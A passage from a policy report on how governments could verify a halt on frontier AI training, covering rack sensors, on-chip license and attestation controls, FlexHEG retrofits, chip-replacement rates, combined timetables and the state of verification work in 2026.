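Governments could reduce the number of sensors by monitoring a random selection of racks. A training run on 2,900 chips would occupy about 46 racks. If sensors covered 5% of the racks at any time, there would be about a 9% chance (0.95<sup>46</sup>) that none of those 46 had one. One site would then need 10,000 sensors, which the factory could make in two months. The owner must not be able to tell which racks have working sensors, so every rack would need an identical sealed housing, most of them empty.

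## Controls built into chips and the time needed to replace old chips

Taps and sensors can reveal a violation but not stop it. An on-chip governance mechanism, a function in or attached to a chip that reports or limits what the chip does, could do both. If it were secure enough, two governments could rely on it without keeping inspectors in every data center. Baker and colleagues think built-in functions could eventually verify an owner's claims with the smallest margin of error.

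The drawback of controls built into chips is the time they take to introduce. Engineers have to design them and chipmakers have to add them to new products, while chips already sold stay in use without them. Published estimates range from under two years to 12 years. Much of the difference depends on whether engineers can add the controls to existing chips or governments have to wait for new chips to replace them.

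### What the controls would do

The simplest control counts a chip's operations. Verifiers would have to add up the counts from thousands of chips, and the hard part is deciding which counts belong to the same model. A developer could train one model in several stages and report each stage as a separate project. The chips would therefore also have to record where their data came from and where it went, without counting any operation twice.

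If chips needed renewable licenses, regulators could stop a chip by not renewing its license. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a design by the researcher James Petrie in which each chip has a computation allowance that it uses up as it runs. To get more, the chip generates a random number, and the regulator uses a secret key to sign a license containing that number. The chip checks the signature against a public key fixed in its circuits. Because the number is new each time, the owner can't reuse an old license. If the allowance runs out, thousands of small security blocks across the chip each shut off a piece of essential circuitry. Ten thousand of these blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100.

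Intel already sells processors with features that customers can pay to unlock later. A proposal from RAND would use a similar lock on AI chips, slowing an unlicensed chip to 1% of its normal speed. The chip would not need an internet connection, because a courier could bring the license on a physical drive.

If every chip needed a license, regulators could begin a halt by refusing to renew them. Each chip would keep running until its license expired, so with three-month licenses, a chip renewed the day before the halt could run for three more months. Weekly licenses would shorten the wait, but a fault in the renewal system would then shut down legitimate work within days. A full shutdown also stops everything else that shares the machine. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) therefore explores chips that normally run AI at full speed and slow it down only when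 needed.

Attestation would let an owner prove what code a chip ran. When the chip starts, protected circuits compute a fingerprint of the software and sign it with a key the manufacturer installed. A verifier checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with an approved program's. The program could then report that a training run stayed below the threshold without revealing the model. But attestation does not prevent the owner from running different software the next day. The verifier would see only a gap in the records and would have to find out what the chip had been doing.

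### What current chips can already do

Many commercial chips already have much of the technology needed for built-in controls, according to *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security. Apple uses this technology to block unauthorized apps on iPhones, and Google uses it to check remotely that chips in its data centers have not been compromised.

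Nvidia's H100 has several of these functions. It counts its floating-point operations, memory accesses and data traffic. Secure boot makes it run only firmware (low-level software) that the manufacturer has signed, and another check appears to stop owners from reinstalling older versions. The H100 also supports confidential computing, which hides code and data from the machine's owner and can produce attestations.

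CNAS suggests using firmware updates to put an early form of license on exported chips. Scher and Thiergart estimate that licenses for current chips would take one to three years. They think a state could very probably defeat these licenses, although cameras and seals would make that harder.

One reason is that the state would possess the chips and could tamper with them. In a voltage-glitching attack, someone briefly disturbs the chip's power supply just as the chip checks its firmware's signature. On a chip without protection against this, the check can wrongly succeed and let the attacker's firmware run. Nvidia designed the H100's counters for debugging, and firmware can access them, so altered firmware might also falsify the counts.

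Confidential computing has similar limits. In early 2025, Nvidia did not claim that its version would withstand sophisticated physical tampering. On the H100, it protects work on a single chip, while a large training run uses thousands. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also cites Intel's SGX, an older technology of this kind that researchers have broken repeatedly.

The manufacturer is another weak point. Only Nvidia can sign firmware for its chips, so the US government could order the company to sign a version that reports false numbers. China could do the same with Huawei. Inspectors could look for hidden circuits by scanning a sample of chips and comparing the scans with the design files, but Baker and colleagues list that comparison as an unsolved engineering problem.

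### The parts of a FlexHEG

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, is a proposed way to make these functions secure enough for rival states. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) set two goals: nobody should be able to bypass the mechanism without permanently disabling the chip, and governments should be able to change the rules without changing the hardware. The four main parts of the design are a secure processor, control over the AI chip, a tamper-proof enclosure and an update process.

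*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) calls the secure processor a "guarantee processor". It checks the AI chip's work against the agreed rules and signs a statement of the result, so confidential data can stay on the device. It can be much simpler than an AI chip, and its designers could publish the whole design for both governments to examine. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests making it powerful enough to recheck the work of one of the 192 computing units in an Nvidia Blackwell chip. To guard against backdoors, a device could contain three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and act only when two produce the same result.

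The guarantee processor also needs control over the AI chip. In the strongest version, all data entering or leaving the chip passes through a component called an interlock. The guarantee processor can inspect this data, encrypt it and decide which other chips can decrypt it. That would let it limit the size of a cluster even if the AI chip were untrustworthy.

Placing the interlock closer to the chip gives it more information, but encryption then takes more computing power. Petrie and Aarne roughly calculate that encrypting the data an H100 sends toward the wider network would take about 0.5% of the chip's computing power, encrypting its fast links to neighboring chips about 3%, and encrypting all its memory traffic about 11%.

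The enclosure protects both processors from tampering. One design embeds a fine conducting mesh in the walls and measures its electrical properties, which change if someone drills through it. When the device detects a change, it erases its secret keys. It could also destroy the AI chip, for example by discharging capacitors into it or triggering thousands of one-time switches in its circuits.

Heat and repairs make such an enclosure difficult to build. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, so air or liquid has to pass through the walls without leaving a path for an attacker's tools. Technicians also need to replace failed chips, but a sealed box is safest if nobody ever opens it. If 5% of chips failed each year, a box with 72 chips would have a 97% chance of needing a repair within a year. Designers could include spare chips and leave the failed ones inside.

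Updates would let governments fix security flaws and lower a compute threshold as algorithms improve. The guarantee processor would accept an update only if enough of the approved governments had signed it. It could also block the chip if the owner missed an update deadline, which might come every three months. The voting rule would be politically sensitive, because requiring every signature would let any one government prevent a change, while requiring only a majority would let that majority impose rules on the rest. A country with its own chip factories could still leave the agreement gradually by making chips without FlexHEGs.

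The case for controls built into chips is weakest on security against a state. Petrie and Aarne found only four devices for sale with the highest rating under the US standard for tamper resistance, and none was an AI chip. They think a state could probably break even the best current enclosures, but they don't know how much it would cost per device.

The cost of opening each enclosure matters because a violator needs many chips. Opening enough enclosures for a 2,900-chip cluster would cost $29 million at $10,000 each, or $2.9 billion at $1 million each. Even the higher total is within the billions that Scher and Thiergart assume a state might spend.

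Tamper evidence, meaning that any break-in leaves a visible mark, may be a better goal when inspectors have access. If a state opened 2,900 enclosures at a site with 200,000 chips, inspectors who examined 300 at random would have about a 99% chance of finding at least one that had been opened. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also argues for tamper evidence and compares it to the IAEA's approach. If a government openly expelled the inspectors and kept the chips, only an enclosure that disabled the chips would help.

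### Fitting a FlexHEG to chips already in use

A retrofit avoids the wait for new AI chips. Petrie and Aarne think the best component to replace is the network interface controller, which connects AI chips to the rest of the data center. A secure version could act as an interlock, and a company other than the AI chip maker could make it. Amazon, for example, already uses its own controllers. The replacement could check traffic between servers directly and read parts of the AI chip's memory, though a skilled attacker might falsify the memory readings. The controller would miss data that travels over direct links inside a server or rack.

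Petrie and Aarne divide the development into four projects. Adapting seals and other tamper-evident protection would take 2 to 10 person-years, and studying existing controllers and designing the secure processor would take 12 to 44. Software that accurately records each computation would take about 24, and the automatic checks at least 14. The total is 52 to 92 person-years, so 40 engineers could in principle finish in about one to two and a half years, but the later projects depend partly on the earlier ones, and the total excludes combining the parts, manufacturing them and installing them. They expect deployment within two to four years if the parts are easy to integrate with current hardware.

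Little of this work has happened. Forecasting AI Futures' *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a blog post from early 2026, reports a successful demonstration of an early FlexHEG prototype in November 2024 but found no FlexHEG projects still active. The prototype that Petrie and Aarne mention measures a chip's power use, which is much easier than controlling the chip. Petrie and Aarne aimed to have FlexHEGs ready for large-scale use by 2027, which now looks unachievable.

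The startup TamperSec is developing physical protection that technicians could add to existing servers, and Earendil is working on hardware that destroys itself when someone tampers with it. These products could supply the enclosure for a retrofit, but the retrofit would still need a secure processor and software to check the computation.

Installing a controller would also take longer than attaching a tap. One per server would mean 6.25 million controllers, the same as the number of server taps. If replacing the controller, sealing the server and testing it took four hours of labor per server, 10,000 technicians would need about 15 months, or less where newer chips need fewer servers.

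### Chips that can only run models

Another option is to make chips that run finished models well but are poor at training. If they were inefficient enough at training, companies could keep serving customers during a halt without anyone checking every computation. The chips also wouldn't rely on licenses, which an attacker might forge. Scher and Thiergart estimate a lead time of one to four years for such chips.

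Several companies, including Groq and Amazon, already sell or design chips for running models, but this specialization doesn't prevent training. Scher and Thiergart cite a blog post in which an engineer trained a model on Amazon's Inferentia. Chips that can perform operations only in a fixed order may be harder to repurpose, though a state could assign many programmers to the problem. Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty, because a developer could generate the model's attempts on the permitted chips and update the model on a smaller hidden cluster.

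Blocking training with software on ordinary chips looks harder, because the operations used in training resemble those used to run a model. Training relies on backpropagation, which calculates how to adjust each parameter. Scher and Thiergart estimate that developing such a block would take 2 to 15 years, and say it may be impossible.

Chipmakers could instead build chips that communicate quickly only with a fixed set of, say, 128 others. This is estimated to take three to five years, compared with at most two years for limiting the cables in existing data centers. A built-in limit would be harder to remove, but both limits become less useful as training needs less communication between chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

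### What the estimates include

CNAS thinks leading chip companies could achieve adequate hardware security with 18 months to four years of work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites the same research for its estimate that wide enough deployment would take another four years, bringing the total to 5.5 to 8 years. Petrie and Aarne allow one to four years to change all leading chip designs, then another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful for frontier development.

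Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang estimate in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026) that custom verification chips would take six to ten years to go from specification to deployment across whole clusters. This is the longest estimate from a research paper. They expect FlexHEGs to take even longer because governments would have to agree on the design.

| Estimate | Years | What it includes |
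|---|---|---|
| Petrie and Aarne: tamper-evident enclosure | 1–3 | Adapting existing seals, locks and cameras, without a secure processor |
| Scher and Thiergart: one FlexHEG retrofit | Under 2 | Design and testing, with installation afterward |
| Petrie and Aarne: retrofit or firmware update | 2–4 | Development and deployment, if integration is easy |
| Scher and Thiergart: FlexHEGs in general | 2–5 | Design and implementation, on old or new chips, with strong political will |
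| Forecasting AI Futures: tamper-evident retrofit | 3–8 | Development and wide deployment, with regular inspections |
| Petrie and Aarne: built into new chips | 3.7–7.9 | Design changes, then replacement of older chips at the frontier |
| CNAS, with four years of deployment | 5.5–8 | Development by leading chip companies, then wide use |
| Peigné - Lefebvre and colleagues: custom chips | 6–10 | Specification, formal checks, manufacture, certification and deployment |
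| Forecasting AI Futures: fully tamper-proof chips | 6–12 | Development, then replacement of chips in major data centers |

The estimates conflict less when retrofits are separated from built-in controls. A tamper-evident retrofit could plausibly take two to four years. Built-in controls need a similar period for development, then several more years for chips that have them to replace older ones. The CNAS report and Petrie and Aarne's report agree, but Onni Aarne worked on both, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if the reports were independent. Scher and Thiergart also draw on the FlexHEG group's earlier work.

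The longer figures also have problems. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list the steps but not how long each one takes, and they use the total to argue for their own alternative. Forecasting AI Futures takes its development time from CNAS, subtracts about a year for recent progress and adds three to five years for replacement. It acknowledges that the adjustment is uncertain.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose an alternative that would use existing AI chips, network taps and zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a calculation was done correctly without revealing the data. They expect a deployable proof of concept in about three years and estimate that the method would add 2–10% to training costs. So far the design covers only the first stage of training for one type of model. It does not cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters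 for each token and include many of today's leading models.

A government could speed up the development of built-in controls by making them a priority for chipmakers. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes a defense contract that the US government could require Nvidia to put ahead of other work. She cites an estimate that convincing FlexHEG prototypes would take about 18 months of concerted effort. But Nvidia introduces a new data center design every one to two years, so a control that narrowly missed one generation might have to wait for the next.

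### How quickly new chips replace old ones

Even if every new chip had a secure control, older chips without one would remain in use. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that a significant fraction of the world's computing capacity would stay outside any hardware controls during the transition to new chips. A simple formula shows how long the transition might last.

Let S₀ be the stock of chips when all new chips start to include the control. If old chips retire at a steady rate r, the number left after t years is S₀e<sup>−rt</sup>. If the total stock grows at rate g, it reaches S₀e<sup>gt</sup>. Dividing the first number by the second gives the share of old chips, so the share with the control is 1 − e<sup>−(g+r)t</sup>.

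Suppose the stock starts at 20.2 million H100-equivalents, the number sold through 2025, and r is 0.2, so chips last five years on average and about 18% of the remaining old ones retire each year. The table shows the result after three years. Doubling every year corresponds to g = 0.69, and the recent 2.5-fold growth in sales to g = 0.92.

| Total stock | Total after three years | Share with the control | Old chips left |
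|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 2.5-fold a year | 316 million | 96% | 11.1 million |
| Doubles every year | 162 million | 93% | 11.1 million |
| Stays constant | 20.2 million | 45% | 11.1 million |
| Shrinks because production stops | 11.1 million | 0% | 11.1 million |

Growth in the total stock of chips reduces the old chips' share but not their number. The share is the better measure if the main concern is a country racing far ahead of its rivals, because old chips would eventually be too few to compete. The number matters for an agreement with a fixed compute threshold, because the remaining 11.1 million H100-equivalents could form about 3,800 clusters, each large enough to reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 100 days.

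Better algorithms would make those old chips more dangerous over time. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year and 18% of the old chips are retired each year, then each year the remaining chips could form about 2.5 times as many clusters large enough to reach that capability as the year before.

Petrie and Aarne's estimate of 2.7 to 3.9 years for replacing old chips depends on rapid growth. It uses an Epoch AI finding that the stock of Nvidia computing power doubled every 10 months. At that pace, old chips would fall to about 11% of the total after 2.7 years and 4% after 3.9, even if none were retired. If the total stayed constant and r were 0.2, falling to those shares would take about 11 and 16 years. Petrie and Aarne note that replacement would take longer if growth were slower, and a halt on chip production would be an extreme case of slower growth.

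The problem is larger with a more current starting point. If the stock reaches about 50 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, about 28 million of those would remain three years later, even if every chip sold in between had the control. If design work delays the first sales of controlled chips by a year, and the stock grows 2.5-fold in that year, the delay would add as many old chips as about four and a half years of retirement would remove.

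The result is sensitive to the assumed retirement rate, r. With r = 0.1, about 15 million of the original 20.2 million H100-equivalents would remain after three years, and with r = 0.33, about 7.5 million. The formula also assumes that new chips are as likely to retire as old ones, and most AI chips are new because sales have grown so fast. If every chip lasted exactly five years and sales had been growing 2.5-fold a year, only about 15% of the stock would retire within three years, leaving about 17 million.

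### Why a halt on production makes retrofits necessary

If a halt stops chip production, no chips with the control arrive to replace the old ones. The total number of chips then shrinks at the retirement rate, so g equals −r, and the share with the control stays at zero however long governments wait. Owners would also have a reason to repair old chips and keep them longer, since they could not buy new ones.

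Governments could keep the old chips switched off or destroy them. If they want the old chips to keep serving models under built-in controls, they have to retrofit the chips. If they keep the chips running without a retrofit, they would need to rely on inspectors, bandwidth limits and devices outside the chips.

Another option is a partial production ban, under which factories could make only controlled chips and would release each one in exchange for old chips with the same computing power, which inspectors would destroy. If sales grow as expected, factories will supply about 30 million H100-equivalents in 2026. At that rate, they could replace a stock of 50 million in about 20 months. This is much faster than waiting for old chips to be retired, but the exchange could start only after engineers had finished designing the controlled chips, and owners or governments would have to pay for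 the replacements.

The later production stopped, the longer retrofits and exchanges would take. Two more years of 2.5-fold annual growth would raise the stock of chips to be retrofitted or exchanged from about 50 million H100-equivalents to about 316 million.

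## A combined timetable and the work that must start early

How soon governments could verify a halt depends on what the halt allows and how much each side lets the other see. The table combines the estimates for registries, inspectors, monitoring devices and chips into one rough timetable. It assumes that work on every tool starts on the day of the decision, that money is plentiful, and that both governments want the agreement to succeed.

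| Time after the decision | What governments could verify | How intrusive the checks would be | What could still escape them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | The largest declared data centers are off, or have their fast cables between racks unplugged | Borrowed inspectors and cameras in the buildings, with no access to code | Smaller sites and undeclared chips |
| One year | Most declared chips are where the registry lists them, and are either off or behind bandwidth limits | Around 1,000 inspectors, plus foreign access to code and messages if AI companies continue their research | Banned work that fits within the limits, and hidden clusters |
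| Three years | Large data centers are probably running only the models they declare | Recording devices on cables and a sealed room where machines check samples, with confidential data staying on site | Well-disguised work, sites without the devices, and hidden clusters |
| Five years | Most declared data centers obey detailed rules on what they compute | Mostly automatic checks that report only whether the owner kept the rules | Small clusters of chips sold before tracking began |

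The entries for three months and one year rely on people, paperwork and fairly simple equipment. Those for three and five years depend on devices that are still designs or prototypes, so they could easily be years late. Chips with built-in controls add little even after five years if the halt also stops chip production.

The checks become less intrusive as devices replace people, so governments that want to start early have to accept more intrusion. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, similarly judged in August 2026 that a reliable international agreement made at that time would probably require large-scale inspections or data center shutdowns.

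### The slowest necessary tool sets the date

The times for the steps within one tool mostly add up, because technicians can't install a device before a factory has made it. Separate teams can build different tools at the same time, so the full system is ready when the last tool it needs is ready.

Suppose a halt lets companies keep serving existing models and needs four tools. The durations below are illustrative but consistent with the estimates for each tool.

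| Tool | Steps, in months | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Registry and chip count | Law and declarations 4, counting 5 | 9 |
| Inspectors | First class 12, later classes 6 | 18 |
| Taps on outside links | Design 6, attack testing 12, manufacture 8, installation 2 | 28 |
| Trusted clusters for recomputation | Design 12, attack testing and joint approval 18, construction 6 | 36 |

The four totals add up to 91 months, but four teams working in parallel would finish in 36. Finishing the registry six months sooner would not shorten that time, and finishing the trusted clusters a year sooner would save only eight months, because the taps would then be finished last. A halt that kept every chip switched off would need only the registry and the inspectors, which would be fully ready in 18 months.

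Needing several tools also makes delay more likely. If each of the four had an 80% chance of being ready on time, and their delays were unrelated, there would be a 41% chance of all four being ready on time.

Developing alternatives has the opposite effect, since any one of the three technical layers that Baker and colleagues describe (built-in functions, taps and sensors) could eventually be enough on its own. If each had a 50% chance of working within three years, the chance that at least one would work by then would be about 88%. In practice the chance is lower, because the layers can fail together. Taps and sensors both depend on the trusted clusters, so a long delay to the clusters would delay both.

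### How three reports judge the whole task

Harack and colleagues, a group led from Oxford, rated whether governments could verify several kinds of AI agreement. They judged that rules for data center computations could not be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort, though they write elsewhere that a few years of intense work would probably be enough. They are less hopeful about an agreement to detect and respond to AI emergencies inside data centers, which they rate "maybe" after five years, and about rules for AI-enabled weapons, which they expect to remain hard to verify.

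They require that verification protect military secrets. They also assume that developers can train large models across many small data centers with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms may rapidly increase what a given amount of compute can do. They think one system could handle all this by combining two main parts, simple verification hardware installed in data centers and a data center that both sides have verified, where machines can check confidential records.

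Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* sounds more pessimistic. It rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative" and finds that the ones most needed for treaties are the least mature. These include counting a chip's operations on the chip itself, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, and enforcement built into hardware. The deployable mechanisms include cloud companies' billing records, which already show how many chip-hours each customer used. These records work well for a regulator when companies cooperate, but each cloud company sees only its own customers, and a state could falsify the records.

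Baker and colleagues give no date, but they list 11 research and infrastructure problems across the three technical layers. For taps, researchers need a way to show from recorded traffic that a cluster ran only the declared work. For sensors, they need ways to detect code or data designed to fool a partial rerun and to predict how much computing a job should take. For built-in functions, engineers need open designs that outsiders have thoroughly tested, and chipmakers then have to adopt them. Baker and colleagues could outline a plausible solution to every problem they identified, but most have yet to be built.

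The reports seem to disagree mostly because they measure different things. Ansari rates how mature each mechanism is now, choosing the more cautious rating wherever sources disagreed. Harack and colleagues ask what governments could achieve if they tried hard, and much of their answer relies on devices outside the AI chip. Immature on-chip controls therefore don't rule out a working system in five years. All three reports agree that technical tools can't yet reliably verify what running chips are doing when a state wants to cheat.

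The papers differ substantively on how small a violation verifiers must be able to catch. Baker and colleagues cover projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, while Harack and colleagues want rules that also reach small data centers. This difference matters more as algorithms improve, because violations then need fewer chips. A system designed to detect thousands of chips could be finished on time and still miss a smaller cluster that had become sufficient for a violation.

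Ansari adds a deadline that the other two verdicts lack. On-chip controls are easiest to introduce while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that this period may last only about as long as it takes to develop and deploy the controls.

The agreement among these reports is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people worked on several of them. Miles Brundage co-wrote both the Oxford-led report and Baker and colleagues' paper. Aaron Scher and Onni Aarne also contributed to the Oxford-led report, and Ansari's development times come from research that Aarne worked on.

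### What has to begin before it is needed

Scher and Thiergart list six measures that governments can't leave until they need them. The table adds where each one stood in late 2026.

| Measure | Why it can't wait | Progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FlexHEGs | Engineers have little experience with fast processors that rivals both trust, and the devices need long testing | An early prototype in 2024, and little visible work since |
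| Trusted data center | Both sides need confidence that no supplier planted a backdoor | Small pilots of parts of the system |
| Tracking and concentrating existing chips | Most lack secure location checks, and every resale makes them harder to trace | Partial public data and a US bill covering exported chips |
| Tracking the chip supply chain | Verification fails if a state can make chips secretly | Export controls, with no shared factory registry |
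| Chips that can only run models | Development and testing take at least two years, followed by mass production | Specialized chips on sale, but none that reliably prevents training |
| Protecting models from theft | Strong enough security could take many years | Capable states can still steal models |

If engineers start designing a FlexHEG two years late, governments get it about two years late, but a late start on security can do permanent damage. If thieves steal a dangerous model from an AI company, no later program can recover every copy. Scher and Thiergart warn that keeping a model inside a few secure buildings may be the only chance to monitor everyone who runs it. According to IFP, AI companies can't currently prevent theft by well-resourced states.

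Chips also become harder to control as they spread, although governments can partly reverse this with financial incentives. Scher and Thiergart suggest tax breaks for startups and universities that move their chips to large data centers, or cheap public computing so they don't need their own. They also advise governments to keep AI data centers out of sensitive military sites, where a rival's inspectors would struggle to get access. These measures need no new technology, and they would make later inspections cheaper even if most of the advanced devices failed.

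Chips that can run models but not train them have the weakest case for early funding, because Scher and Thiergart say it may be effectively impossible to make them secure against a capable state. The trusted data center has the strongest case, because it is on Scher and Thiergart's list, it is half of the Oxford-led group's system, and both of Baker and colleagues' off-chip layers will probably need something like it.

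### What two years of early design would gain

Suppose governments decide at the end of 2028 on a halt, and their agreement requires trusted clusters and a secure retrofit for existing chips. The clusters take 36 months, as before. The retrofit takes 48 months, with 24 for design, 12 for attack testing, and 12 for manufacture and installation. If nobody has done any work in advance, the system is ready at the end of 2032.

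Suppose engineers start designing the retrofit at the end of 2026 and finish the design just as governments decide. The retrofit is then ready at the end of 2030, but the trusted clusters aren't ready until the end of 2031, so two years of early work shorten the wait for both tools by only one year. If another team also completes the clusters' 12-month design before the decision, both tools are ready at the end of 2030 and the wait is two years shorter.

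Those two years would matter a lot if algorithms kept improving at the recent pace. A model that needed 2,900 chips at the end of 2028 would need about 320 after two years and about 36 after four, which would fit in a single rack. A halt on AI research should slow this improvement, though nobody knows by how much.

Designing in advance costs little compared with the data centers it would help to monitor. Petrie and Aarne's estimate of 52 to 92 person-years for a retrofit comes to about $21–37 million if each engineer costs $400,000 a year. IFP cites a RAND estimate of $37–50 million for a small, highly secure data center. That estimate is for protecting models from theft, so a facility that two rivals both trust could cost more. At the top of both ranges, the two projects together would cost less than 1% of the $9.3 billion that Epoch AI estimates for Colossus 1.

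The main risk of starting early is designing for the wrong equipment. A network controller made for 2026 racks may not fit those of 2029. Work on attack testing, recomputation software and rules for disputes should stay useful longer than any particular circuit board design.

### What could shorten the wait

Money would help most with research and testing. Engineers need AI hardware they can take apart and sometimes break. IFP reports that one advanced server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and a full rack over $3 million. A good cluster for prototypes might cost tens of millions. With enough money, several teams could try different designs at once. Governments could also pay for early production and for training more inspectors at a time.

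Emergency powers could move verification equipment ahead of commercial orders. Hastings-Woodhouse says the US Defense Production Act may let the president make companies accept contracts needed for national defense. A literal reading also gives the president control over the supply of essential materials and services, though she notes people dispute whether this would work in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. These powers could get American suppliers to deliver parts sooner, but they would not bind a factory in Taiwan or China.

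AI is already speeding up chip design. Before manufacture, engineers have to check that a design behaves as intended, and George Mason University's *A less-fuzzy future for hardware verification* (2026) calls this one of the most difficult and expensive steps in the process. The US Navy's research office is funding a three-year project at the university that uses AI to find security flaws. Part of the checking is writing assertions, which are precise statements of what a circuit must or must not do. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that AI agents from the startup ChipAgents cut the time needed to write them by more than 99%.

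The total saving is smaller because AI can't speed up every step equally. If AI cut the retrofit's design time from 24 months to 6, the whole project would take 30 months instead of 48. Even if AI could produce the design overnight, the other steps would still take two years. AI could shorten the attack testing too, but the same systems help attackers. IFP reports that AI's cyber capabilities are doubling roughly every five months, so a device that passed its tests in 2027 might need retesting before installation in 2029.

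Fabrication is harder to rush. A factory takes months to turn a finished design into working chips, and engineers who find a flaw in the first batch have to wait for another. Governments can speed up installation somewhat by hiring more technicians and switching off the servers during the work.

Neither money nor AI can make a rival trust the equipment. Heavy use of AI might make trust harder, because one government would have to accept circuits or software designed by the other's AI systems. Working together from the start may be the best way to save time. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026) discusses how to do verification research that both countries would trust. It is encouraging that Chinese and Western researchers wrote the paper together, but they say that finding arrangements both countries can accept will take more research, testing and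 discussion with officials and companies. Neither government has to accept what the researchers agree on.

### Preparation in 2026

IFP estimates that "barely 50" people worldwide work on technical AI verification, even by some optimistic measures. More people are interested in it. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that over 100 researchers and engineers attended a one-day meeting on May 17, held by the research groups FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety. Many of them probably work mainly on related problems in computer security.

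The Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, initiated a smaller workshop in Berkeley, California, for about 40 people from companies, universities and nonprofits. Participants mostly agreed that the first things to build were devices that technicians can add to existing data centers and a secure cluster that checks the owner's declarations and can send out very little information. They thought they could build small but realistic demonstrations from parts already on sale. They also found that the field was short of people and money, and that China had almost no researchers working on verification for a treaty.

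Engineers have started building some of these systems. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot that combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200s. Amodo is also working on traffic fingerprints, power measurements and memory erasure. Lucid Computing has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers so that a government-funded team can attack it. The attackers control the test plan and publish their results, including the failures. Their work is valuable because attack testing takes up much of the lead time in the estimates above, and most designs have not reached that stage. These projects are still far smaller than a site with 200,000 chips, and a rival government would want to run its own tests.

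Auditing inside AI companies is moving faster. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, with standards for internal controls to follow in January. The auditors will check American companies for an American program, so China would have little reason to rely on their findings. But the auditors could gain experience that a later inspectorate needs.

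Such auditors could check how companies divide their compute. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that companies regularly report how much goes to AI research, safety work and serving customers, and that outside auditors verify the figures. He argues that nearly every plan to slow AI without switching off the chips needs this information.

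In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) think that the basic form of auditing would not withstand the pressure to cheat during a slowdown, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. That would be accurate enough to show that a company had moved half its compute from research to serving customers, but much too loose for a strict training ban. In a company with a million H100-equivalents, 6% is 60,000 of them, which could perform 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in about five days.

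IFP has the most detailed plan for expanding this work. It wants the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and industry to lead a consortium that would fund prototypes, provide shared test hardware and build a pilot data center whose workloads outsiders can verify. It also asks DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and the National Science Foundation to start their own programs. IFP recommends at least $84 million a year for CAISI, though that would cover all of the center's work.

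The plan also includes a contest that would begin attack testing early. Each team would get a small cluster and make mock agreements with the others about how to use it. Teams would win prizes for breaking an agreement without getting caught, or for proving that another team had broken one. The contest could reveal weaknesses years before a treaty depended on the equipment, and it would train people to find them.

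Some of IFP's other recommendations could make a rival less willing to accept the results. It wants US intelligence agencies to test the pilot data center for weaknesses, and it wants tighter chip controls to extend the American lead over China. Chinese officials might reasonably suspect that equipment from such a program served American interests. IFP does, however, recommend using the US–China dialogue on AI to prepare verification measures. Chinese engineers would probably need to join while the designs could still change, because they could only accept or reject a finished American device.

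## Whether a phased halt can begin before the tools are ready

If governments agreed on a halt tomorrow, borrowed inspectors could reach the largest data centers within weeks, but equipment that can reliably check running chips is probably about three years away. Governments would have to choose between starting a phased halt with crude checks and waiting for better ones.

### What four plans need on the first day

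The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues could start with methods that already exist. It bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and requires approval for those above 10<sup>22</sup>. A separate ceiling of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP applies to further training of models that predate the agreement, because many are already public and governments can't recall the copies. These limits apply at once, while countries get 120 days to register their chips. The treaty's technical body would develop better monitoring devices later. Until those work, the treaty relies on resident inspectors and on switching chips off. If inspectors can't track a factory's AI chips, the factory has to stop making them until inspectors can.

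An appendix to the draft describes a slower, six-stage route in which the halt waits for tests instead of starting with crude checks. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration, chip tracking and verification research. Next they would exchange confidential annual reports on their most important AI systems and data centers, and announce large training runs in advance. They would then negotiate limits and test ways to check what chips are doing, before the full agreement took effect in the fourth stage. The last two stages cover preparing for superintelligence and developing it safely. Scher and colleagues include this sequence because the political will for the full agreement does not exist yet, but they call it hypothetical and give no dates for it.

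*A Narrow Path*, a plan by Miotti and colleagues (2025), also relies mostly on familiar methods. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it includes a chip registry, licenses for developers, official approval before training, and inspectors in data centers. Cloud companies would check who their customers are, and governments would search for hidden sites using satellites, aircraft and electricity data. Koopmanschap and Barten list neither monitoring devices nor reruns of declared work among the plan's measures, but the plan includes kill switches for shutting down chips. Secure switches would take time to build, but in the meantime inspectors could watch an operator cut a building's power.

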